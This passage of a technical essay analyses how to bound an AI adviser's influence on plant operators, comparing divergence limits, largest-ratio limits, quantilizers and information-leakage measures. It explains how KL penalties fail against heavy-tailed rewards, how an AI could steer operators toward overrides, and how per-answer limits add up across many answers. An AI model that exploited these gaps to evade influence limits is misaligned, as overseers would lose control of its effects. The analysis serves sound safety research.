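The ratio is a poor target by itself, because a one-bit message that helps slightly can score higher than a long message that prevents every error. Engineers can instead set a limit on the loss of performance and look for the fewest bits that keep the loss within that limit. This approach adapts Shannon's rate–distortion theory, which finds the fewest bits needed to describe a source with a given amount of error. According to *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the adapted versions measure error by its effect on the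 decision instead of by how accurately the receiver can reconstruct the source.

Three more metrics apply to systems that send updates over time. Age of information is the time since the sensor took the newest reading that the controller has. If that reading dates from time u, its age at time t is t − u.

Age of incorrect information multiplies how wrong the controller's estimate is by how long it has been wrong. *Towards Goal-Oriented Semantic Communications* (2023) explains that the measure therefore reflects both the severity and the duration of an error. It is zero whenever the estimate is right, even if the reading is old.

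Cost of actuation error is the cost of acting on a wrong estimate. *Goal-oriented Tensor* (2023) assigns a separate cost C(X, X̂) to each pair of true state X and estimated state X̂, and the aim is to minimize the long-term average cost.

These metrics can rank the same transmissions differently. Suppose the tank is normal for steps 1 to 4, hot for steps 5 and 6, and normal again for steps 7 and 8. The controller starts with a reading of "normal" from step 0 and assumes that its newest reading still holds. The sensor can send two updates, which arrive immediately. Failing to cool a hot tank costs 10 per step, and cooling a normal one costs 1. These are the totals over the eight steps:

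| Steps at which the sensor sends | Age of information | Age of incorrect information | Cost of actuation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 and 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 and 7 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 7 | 16 | 1 | 10 |

Age of information favors the evenly spaced updates at steps 3 and 6, which do worst on the other two metrics. Talli and colleagues make the same criticism of age-based policies, which can leave a sudden change unreported for a long time and spend capacity on irrelevant data.

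The other two metrics both rank updates at steps 5 and 7, when the tank changes, as best, but they rank different pairs second. Updates at steps 6 and 7 leave the controller wrong for only one step, but the tank is hot and uncooled during that step. Updates at steps 3 and 5 leave it wrong for two steps, during which it cools a tank that doesn't need it. The cost of actuation error ranks steps 3 and 5 second, but if the penalty for an uncooled step were less than 2 instead of 10, it would rank steps 6 and 7 second, as the other metric does.

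The designers therefore have to know how much harm each kind of error does. *Goal-oriented Tensor* proposes adding dimensions to the table of these harms, which could let the harm from an error depend on circumstances such as how full the tank is. *Age of Information Minimization in Goal-Oriented Communication* (2025) considers age and cost of actuation error together, because age measures only timeliness. It also notes that a receiver that can tolerate larger errors needs fewer updates.

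### Grouping messages by the best action

In September 2026, Niu and Zhang (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information*, proposed a general theory of communication for a task. They first group messages that have the same meaning. They then group meanings that have the same best action, according to a utility function that scores each action in each situation. Pragmatic entropy is the ordinary entropy of the final groups:

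H_p = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a)

Here P(a) is the total probability of the messages for which action a is best.

Suppose 1,024 equally likely messages express 16 equally likely meanings, and each of two actions is best for half of the meanings. The messages have 10 bits of Shannon entropy, 4 bits of semantic entropy and 1 bit of pragmatic entropy. The message determines the meaning and the meaning determines the best action, so semantic entropy can never exceed Shannon entropy, and pragmatic entropy can never exceed semantic entropy.

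Niu and Zhang give the example of a car at a traffic light with four states: green, yellow, a short red and a long red. Their probabilities are 0.23, 0.22, 0.25 and 0.30, which gives an entropy of 1.99 bits. Green and yellow both mean "proceed with caution", so there are three meanings, with an entropy of 1.54 bits. The car should stop for either kind of red, so there are only two actions, with an entropy of 0.99 bits.

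The theory requires all messages in a meaning group to have the same best action, and any group that breaks this rule has to be split. Niu and Zhang's first example breaks it by grouping green with yellow, even though its utility table makes stopping better than going at a yellow light. They report a pragmatic entropy of 0.47 bits, but splitting the group would give 0.97 bits. The same problem could easily arise with advice. "The sensor may be faulty" has the same meaning in a drill and in an emergency, but the best response may differ.

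Niu and Zhang also define a pragmatic capacity for a channel, which is at least as large as Shannon's capacity and can be larger. This is consistent with Shannon's proof that no code can reliably exceed a channel's capacity, because his proof requires the receiver to recover the exact message, while Niu and Zhang only require it to recover the action. Their coding theorem still counts the sender's choice of wording as part of the rate.

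Suppose a sender picks one of 1,024 messages, half of which mean "approve" and half "reject". The channel replaces each message with a random one that has the same meaning. The receiver always learns the decision but never the original wording, so the channel's Shannon capacity is 1 bit per message. Niu and Zhang would count 10 bits per message, 1 for the decision and 9 for a choice of wording that the receiver doesn't need to recover.

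Niu and Zhang's larger capacity is therefore consistent with Shannon's theorem, but it doesn't let a sender convey more decisions. They sometimes describe it as the maximum rate of reliably conveying actions, which is misleading. In one of their numerical examples, the capacity is 2 bits per use of the channel even though the transmission power is zero. The receiver gets only noise, so it can't learn anything about which action the sender has in mind. Shannon's capacity still limits how many bits about the action a receiver can reliably recover.

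### Reaching a goal without a shared language

The systems described so far assume that the sender and receiver agree on what each message means. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) drops this assumption. In its example, a computer wants to print an image but doesn't know which format the printer uses. Even over a perfect channel, the printer may produce nothing or print nonsense.

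The theory of goal-oriented communication judges communication by whether it achieves the user's goal. Its model has a user, a server and a third party called the referee or the world. When a computer prints a document, the computer is the user and the printer is the server. A goal specifies which histories of the world are acceptable. For a series of printed pages, the goal could be that every page is correct, that every page is correct after a few initial mistakes, or that mistakes are rare. The theory doesn't favor any of these goals.

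The user doesn't know which server it has, but it may be able to tell whether it is succeeding, which Goldreich and colleagues call sensing. For tasks that end, *Brief Announcement* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) requires sensing to be safe and viable. Sensing is safe if, roughly, it signals success only when the user has achieved the goal. It is viable if, with each server, some user strategy would produce a signal of success.

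Goldreich and colleagues' main theorem is that, if safe and viable sensing exists for a class of servers, a single user strategy can achieve the goal with any server in the class. A computer using a printer, for example, tries one format after another and checks what comes out. If a server responds only to the right 20-bit password, the user may need about a million attempts. Goldreich and colleagues prove that some such delay is unavoidable in general, and they present their strategies as proofs of what is possible, not as designs to build.

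This theory requires less agreement than the engineering metrics do. The server doesn't have to share the user's goal or language, as long as some user could achieve the goal with its help. In an earlier paper, *Universal Semantic Communication II*, Juba and Sudan (2009) wrote that parties can communicate without a common language if their goals are verifiable and compatible.

Both conditions are hard to meet with advice about an alarm. The operator can rephrase a question to check whether the AI has understood it, but needs independent evidence to check whether the sensor is faulty. The AI's assurance isn't safe sensing, because a mistaken AI would give the same assurance.

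Trial and error also requires mistakes to be recoverable. *Brief Announcement* considers only "forgiving" goals, for which any unsuccessful beginning can still lead to success. A computer that wastes a few sheets of paper on the wrong format can still print the image, but an operator who overrides the shutdown during a real emergency may not be able to try again.

### From controllers to human readers

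The most useful idea for AI advice is to score errors by their consequences. Wrongly telling an operator that a sensor is working can cause an accident, while wrongly saying it is faulty can cause a needless shutdown, even though both errors may change the operator's beliefs equally. A table of losses for each error can represent this difference, but a divergence between the operator's beliefs before and after the answer can't. The idea of implicit information also applies to AI advice, since an operator who expects warnings learns something from an AI's silence.

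Niu and Zhang list conversations with language models among their applications, in which the user asks a question, the model responds, and the user acts on the response. But they acknowledge that their theory needs explicit probabilities and an explicit utility function, and they leave social and cognitive settings that lack these to future work.

Unlike a controller, an operator is also not designed to respond in the best way. Suppose half of all alarms come from a faulty sensor, and the AI identifies the sensor's state correctly 95 percent of the time. A needless shutdown has a loss of 1, and overriding a necessary one has a loss of 100. If the AI's answer is "faulty", the expected loss is 5 for an override and 0.95 for a shutdown, so the operator should let the plant shut down. The operator should do the same if the answer is "working".

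By Niu and Zhang's definition, the AI's answers have zero pragmatic entropy because the best action never changes. The answers' value of information, which is the average gain in utility from having them, is also zero. It can't be negative because the theory assumes that the receiver makes the best use of the answers. But an operator who simply trusts the AI would override whenever it answers "faulty", and the average loss per alarm would rise from 0.5 without the AI to about 2.5. Weinberger's measure would reflect this change because it is based on what readers actually do rather than on the best action.

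The result also depends on who sets the costs. If the designers put the cost of a wrong override at 10 instead of 100, the expected cost of overriding after "faulty" falls to 0.5, and overriding becomes the best action. An AI built to minimize the cost of actuation error would then steer the operator toward overrides. In a control system, the same designers choose the goal that the sensor and the controller serve. With an AI, the developer, the plant's managers and the operator may disagree about the goal, and the AI may have been trained toward one that none of them would endorse.

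Even with the right costs, a system can score well on these metrics by having effects that a safety limit would restrict. Niu and Zhang define a system's best performance as the largest possible value of its information minus the cost of the power, bandwidth or other resources it uses. This formula assigns no cost to changing the receiver's action. If the operator always followed an AI that was always right, the cost of actuation error would be zero, and an engineer would consider the system a complete success. Yet the AI would determine every override, and its answers could average about five bits of pragmatic information over actions, as in the earlier example.

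Penalizing the AI for each message wouldn't solve this problem. If the penalty per message in the tank example rose from 0.5 to 2, a sensor that could predict how long each change would last would stop reporting changes of one or two steps, since those reports gain at most 1.9. It would still report changes of three steps or more, so the remaining messages would be those with the largest effects.

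## Which quantity a limit on AI influence should bound

Charging an AI for each message leaves it free to send the few that matter most. An influence bound is different, because it guarantees that the AI's answers can't change outcomes by more than a stated amount. To protect the plant, the quantity it limits would have to pass four tests:

- It counts false and implied content. An operator who overrides the shutdown because of a misleading "some" does the same damage as one who does so because of a lie.
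- It has a stated baseline. "Yes" doubles the rate of overrides compared with a random answer, but multiplies it by about 922 compared with silence.
- It covers the worst answer as well as the average, since a rare but disastrous answer barely changes an average.
- It reflects the stakes, so that an error about the sensor can count for more than an error about the clock.

Limits on entropy or reading speed fail these tests because a "yes" needs only one bit and is quick to read. The divergence between the probabilities of outcomes with and without an answer does better. It counts false and implied content if it changes what happens, and designers can apply it to each answer separately, but it accounts for stakes much less well.

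### What a divergence limit guarantees

Suppose no answer may have a divergence above D bits over outcomes. Let q be the baseline probability of an accident and p its probability after the answer. Grouping all outcomes into "accident" and "no accident" can't increase the divergence, so

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ D

Expanding the logarithms gives three parts. The terms p log₂ p and (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) add up to minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event, which is never below −1. The term (1 − p) log₂[1/(1 − q)] is never negative. The remaining term is p log₂(1/q), so p log₂(1/q) − 1 ≤ D, and therefore

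p ≤ (D + 1)/log₂(1/q)

With a limit of 2 bits and a baseline q of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the ceiling is 3/20, or 0.15, and the exact maximum is about 0.13. The limit stops the AI from making the accident likely, but allows it to make the accident more than 100,000 times as likely as the baseline. The ceiling falls slowly for rarer events because it depends on the logarithm of q. For an accident with a baseline of one in a trillion, it is about 0.075.

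The formula is no help for very small limits, because of the 1 added to D. If losses have a known maximum size, Pinsker's inequality works better. It says that a divergence of D bits can't change the probability of any event by more than

√(D ln 2 / 2)

If no outcome causes a loss greater than L, the answer can't raise the expected loss by more than L times this amount. A limit of 0.02 bits keeps the increase below 8.3 percent of L. That may be acceptable when L is the loss from a ruined batch of product, but not when L is the loss from an explosion. Using Pinsker's inequality to keep the increase below a millionth of L would take a limit of about three trillionths of a bit, which would block practically all advice.

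### Small divergences and large losses

Suppose an answer raises the probability of a disaster from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The divergence is

0.0001 log₂ 100 + 0.9999 log₂(0.9999/0.999999) ≈ 0.0005 bits

The expected loss is now 100 times as large, up from $10,000 to $1 million if the disaster would cost $10 billion. Yet the same divergence would move an even choice only from 50 to about 51.3 percent. A limit strict enough to stop an AI from shifting an even choice between two lunches by two percentage points could still allow this answer.

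The divergence is so small because it averages the logarithm of the ratio over the new probabilities. The factor of 100 gets a weight of only one in ten thousand, however bad the disaster would be.

A similar result holds for AI training. Developers often train a language model to give answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. They subtract a penalty for divergence from the original model, hoping to keep the new one close to behavior that the reward model scores correctly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this can fail if the rewards are heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. For any such reward, a model can reach an average reward as high as you like while its divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero.

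The proof works by raising the probability of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, because c/t times t is c. For example, suppose the original model gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and c is 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the probability rises from one in a billion to one in 100, and the divergence is 0.22 bits. With a threshold of a million, it rises from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000, and the divergence is 0.0004 bits. The average reward rises by at least about 10 in both cases.

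The theorem holds for any heavy-tailed quantity, including losses. If the losses from a reader's actions are heavy-tailed, no positive limit on divergence, however small, can by itself limit the expected loss. Whether an AI could find answers with such effects depends on its readers and on what they control.

Kwa and colleagues also found evidence that the problem may be less serious in training. They tested two reward models, one on 30,000 random strings of text and the other on both random strings and 16,000 answers from a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. For light-tailed quantities, a limit on divergence does limit the average. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A model that produced the highest-scoring example 1 percent of the time would diverge from the original model by about 19 bits and gain less than 0.03 in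 average reward.

Losses in the world, by contrast, can be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that financial returns are, and the costs of industrial accidents may well be too. Capping the losses in the calculation would hide the disasters that the limit is supposed to prevent. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about a stock-trading AI. If its developers clip its rewards to a fixed range, it has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

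Later work on safe training still relies on such caps. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) analyzes a method that draws N answers from a reference model and picks one, favoring high reward and low cost. The paper's limits on the divergence assume that rewards and costs have known maximum sizes. Even without this assumption, the method can't make any answer more than N times as likely as it was under the reference model, because each answer has only N chances to appear.

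### Limiting the largest ratio

A limit of k bits on the largest-ratio divergence means that, for every outcome x,

p(x) ≤ 2ᵏ q(x)

Now let L(x) be the loss from outcome x, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by L(x) and adding up over the outcomes gives

Σ p(x) L(x) ≤ 2ᵏ Σ q(x) L(x)

The answer can therefore multiply the expected loss by at most 2ᵏ. This holds for every non-negative loss with a finite baseline average, including heavy-tailed ones, so the designers don't need to know in advance which losses matter. No weaker limit would guarantee this for every loss, because when one outcome has a loss of 1 and all others have a loss of 0, the guarantee is the ratio limit for that outcome.

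For a disaster with a baseline of one in a million, the two kinds of limit allow very different risks:

| Limit per answer | Highest risk under a divergence limit | Highest risk under a largest-ratio limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 bits | 1,150 in a million | 1.007 in a million |
| 0.1 bits | 8,600 in a million | 1.07 in a million |
| 1 bit | 68,000 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 2 bits | 128,000 in a million | 4 in a million |

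The two measures nearly agree when an answer makes a rare outcome likely. The operator's "yes" measures 9.85 bits by the largest ratio and 8.53 bits by divergence, which is Weinberger's pragmatic information. They differ most when the outcome becomes more likely but remains rare. Raising the chance of the disaster from one in a million to one in ten thousand measures 6.6 bits by the largest ratio and 0.0005 bits by divergence.

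The guarantee holds only if losses can't be negative. Suppose a trader has an even chance of gaining or losing $100, so the expected loss is zero. A limit of one bit lets an AI make the loss certain, which raises the expected loss to $100, even though doubling zero gives zero. For the guarantee to apply, losses must be measured from the best outcome, the $100 gain. The possible losses are then $0 and $200, and the AI doubles the expected loss from $100 to $200, as the limit allows.

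This example also shows that the limit is loose for common outcomes, since one bit is enough to turn an even chance into a certainty. A divergence limit of 0.03 bits would cap the probability of the same outcome at about 60 percent. Designers worried about both elections and explosions would probably want to limit both quantities.

### Quantilizers and the choice of baseline

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer puts a largest-ratio limit on an AI's actions instead of on their outcomes. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, explains the guarantee. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10 percent of a base distribution has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution. For the top 1 percent, the factor is 100. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee on costs does better at the stated goal.

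At the plant, the actions are answers, and the guarantee extends from the answers to their consequences. Suppose the AI gives each answer at most 2ᵏ times as often as an experienced engineer would. Then

P(accident) = Σ P(answer) P(accident | answer) ≤ 2ᵏ × P(accident with the engineer)

If the engineer's answers would lead to an accident one time in a million, an AI with a limit of 3 bits would lead to one at most 8 times in a million. Nobody has to predict what operators will do with any particular answer, which is a large practical advantage over a limit that compares outcomes with what would happen if the AI said nothing. But the bound assumes that operators respond to the AI's words as they would to the engineer's. An operator who trusts the AI more might override after a hesitant "possibly faulty" that they would have questioned from a colleague.

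A quantilizer's guarantee also depends on why its base distribution is safe. Carey divides performance into the goal given to the AI and everything the designers omitted from it. If the omitted part can do only limited good, a quantilizer multiplies the demonstrators' average shortfall by at most the usual factor, apart from a term that depends on how much good is possible. Without such a limit, Carey finds that only plain imitation of the demonstrators has a guarantee. Their average might look acceptable only because rare, very good results offset bad ones, and a quantilizer might select the bad ones.

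Carey also examines methods that add a reward for imitation to the main reward. These can do arbitrarily badly, because a high enough main reward can outweigh the imitation reward, even for an action the demonstrators would never take. A ratio limit rules out such actions completely, since any multiple of zero is zero.

MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make many decisions. Suppose a plant has 20 valves, an engineer would leave each one open half the time, and only one of the roughly one million combinations causes an explosion. An AI that gives one answer per valve, and may at most double the probability of each setting, could choose that combination every time. Each answer stays within its limit of one bit, but the limits add up to 20 bits. Designers would have to limit the whole series instead. A limit of 2 bits, split evenly over 20 answers, allows 0.1 bits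 for each, so no setting could become more than about 7 percent more likely.

### Guessing a secret

Computer scientists faced a similar choice when they tried to measure how much a program reveals about a secret. They wanted to tolerate small leaks because practical systems can't avoid them, and mutual information was the obvious measure. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), Geoffrey Smith argued that a measure of leakage in bits has to come with a security guarantee, and that the usual Shannon measures don't provide one.

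Smith compared programs that leak about the same number of bits on average but differ greatly in how easily an attacker can guess the secret. Suppose the secret is a random 80-bit key. One program prints the whole key if its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise prints nothing. Another always prints the last 11 bits.

| Program | Mutual information | Chance of guessing the key in one try |
|---|---|---|
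| Prints one key in eight in full | 10.2 bits | 1 in 8 |
| Always prints the last 11 digits | 11 bits | 1 in 2⁶⁹ |

The first program is slightly safer by mutual information, but an attacker who sees its output guesses the key correctly one time in eight. Smith (2011), in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy*, describes an alternative that measures the leak as the logarithm of the factor by which the output raises the attacker's chance of guessing correctly. By this measure, the first program leaks 77 bits and the second leaks 11.

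An attacker may need only part of a secret, a value close to it, or a correct guess within several tries. To cover such cases, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012) introduced g-leakage in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, where a function g states how much an attacker gains from each guess for each possible secret. For example, a burglar with three tries at a four-digit lock has a 3 in 10,000 chance of opening it, and learning the first digit raises that to 3 in 1,000. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) extends this approach with a family of measures of how many times larger the attacker's expected gain becomes.

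Defenders rarely know what an attacker wants. *An Axiomatic Approach to Quantitative Information Flow*, by Alvim and colleagues, lists a result that helps with this. The largest min-entropy leakage over all possible priors is an upper limit on g-leakage for every non-negative gain function. A program with n possible outputs can multiply any such gain by at most n, the same factor as in the 2ᵏ inequality.

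The comparison is imperfect because g-leakage assumes an attacker who makes the best use of what leaks about a secret, while an AI's answer acts on a reader who may use it badly. G-leakage also averages over the program's outputs, so a limit on each answer is stricter than a limit on the average.

### Scrambling the information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, address stakes more directly. They define a system's semantic information as the information about its surroundings that it needs to continue existing. To find out how much a system needs, they imagine scrambling the information and observing whether the system survives.

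One of their examples is a bird that remembers where it has hidden food in a forest. If someone swapped such birds between forests at random, their memories would no longer match the hiding places, and more birds would die within a year. Swapping rocks between fields would barely affect the rocks. The birds' information therefore has high value for their survival, and the rocks' has almost none.

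Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure survival by minus the entropy of the system's possible states, because a living thing has to stay within a tiny fraction of the ways its atoms could be arranged. The value of the information is how much this measure falls when the information is scrambled. They define semantic information as the information that remains after the most thorough partial scrambling that does not lower the measure.

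Kolchinsky and Wolpert demonstrate this with a simulated agent that looks for food in a row of five locations. The agent starts in the middle and knows where the food is, which takes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. It can eat food at most one step away, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in one of the three middle locations, which takes 1.37 bits. The value of the information is 22.1 bits, because an agent without it often starves and enters a high-entropy "death" state. Each bit the agent held was worth about 9.5 bits of survival, and they note that the benefit of a bit can be arbitrarily large.

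Value can also be negative. In another version of the simulation, the agent moves away from the food, so it would do better without the information. The amount of semantic information is never negative, because it counts the bits that affect survival in either direction. Weinberger similarly separates the amount of pragmatic information from its usefulness.

At the plant, the equivalent test would shuffle the AI's answers among alarms. Suppose half of the alarms are real, the AI is always right, and operators override nine in ten alarms that the AI calls faulty. Shuffling would raise the share of real alarms they override from about one in 1,000 to about 45 percent, so the information in the answers clearly matters to the plant's survival. But like mutual information, the measure would be zero for an AI that always said "yes", because shuffling doesn't change how often the AI gives each answer.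 A test of influence has to remove the answers or replace them with a safe adviser's.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave several choices to the analyst, including where the system ends, how long to wait, and what counts as survival. For people, they suggest a period between a tenth of a second and 100 years. A plant that survives the next hour may still fail next month because of a maintenance decision the AI recommended today. Low entropy is also a poor measure of what the managers want, since a plant that has shut down permanently may be in a very predictable state. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can have low entropy and still be outside the states in which it functions.

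### Baselines for rare acts

A ratio limit is only as reliable as its baseline, and the accident rate is even harder to measure than the override rate. To be 95 percent confident that the risk of an accident per alarm is below four in a million, the plant would need about 750,000 alarms without an accident.

Engineers can sometimes calculate a rare probability from more common ones. Suppose one alarm in 10 is real, an operator without advice overrides one in 1,024, and the emergency relief valve fails one time in 100. If these events are independent, the baseline risk is about one in a million. A "yes" from the AI raises that risk about 922-fold by making the operator more likely to override the alarm. But an AI that also advises on maintenance could affect the relief valve too, and the events would no longer be independent.

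The plant could also set an absolute limit with no baseline, for example that no answer may raise the probability of an accident above two in a million. This would reflect the stakes directly, but someone would have to predict the consequences of each answer. A quantilizer needs only the probabilities of the engineer's answers, which a model trained to imitate engineers could supply. But if the model gave "no" a probability close to 1, the quantilizer would almost never allow a "yes", even when the AI had found a fault the engineer would miss.

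### Valuable advice that a strict limit blocks

Like the 2ᵏ ceiling, a limit on the probability of an act applies even when the act is right. If the plant limits overrides to 3 bits above the baseline of 1/1024, operators can override at most one alarm in 128 after any answer, so the AI can hardly help them when the sensor is faulty and a shutdown would be costly. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025), a paper on making decisions from uncertain predictions, describes the extreme case, in which ignoring the predictions always ensures safety but leaves them with no practical use.

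The problem is smaller if the limit applies to accidents instead of overrides. Suppose half of all alarms are real, and overriding a real one always causes an accident. Without the AI, the risk of an accident is one in 2,048 per alarm. A one-bit limit allows this risk to double. If operators override after nine in ten "faulty" answers, the AI stays within the limit as long as it wrongly calls a working sensor faulty in no more than about one in 920 real alarms. It can then report every faulty sensor, and operators will override 90 percent of false alarms instead of one in 1,024.

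This would be a good trade for the plant, but it depends on evidence that the AI is that accurate. It also gives up some protection against unforeseen losses. A ratio limit over a detailed list of outcomes covers any loss that depends on those outcomes, but it also restricts many good ones. A limit that covers only accidents leaves the good outcomes unrestricted, along with any damage that the plant's managers didn't think to count as an accident.
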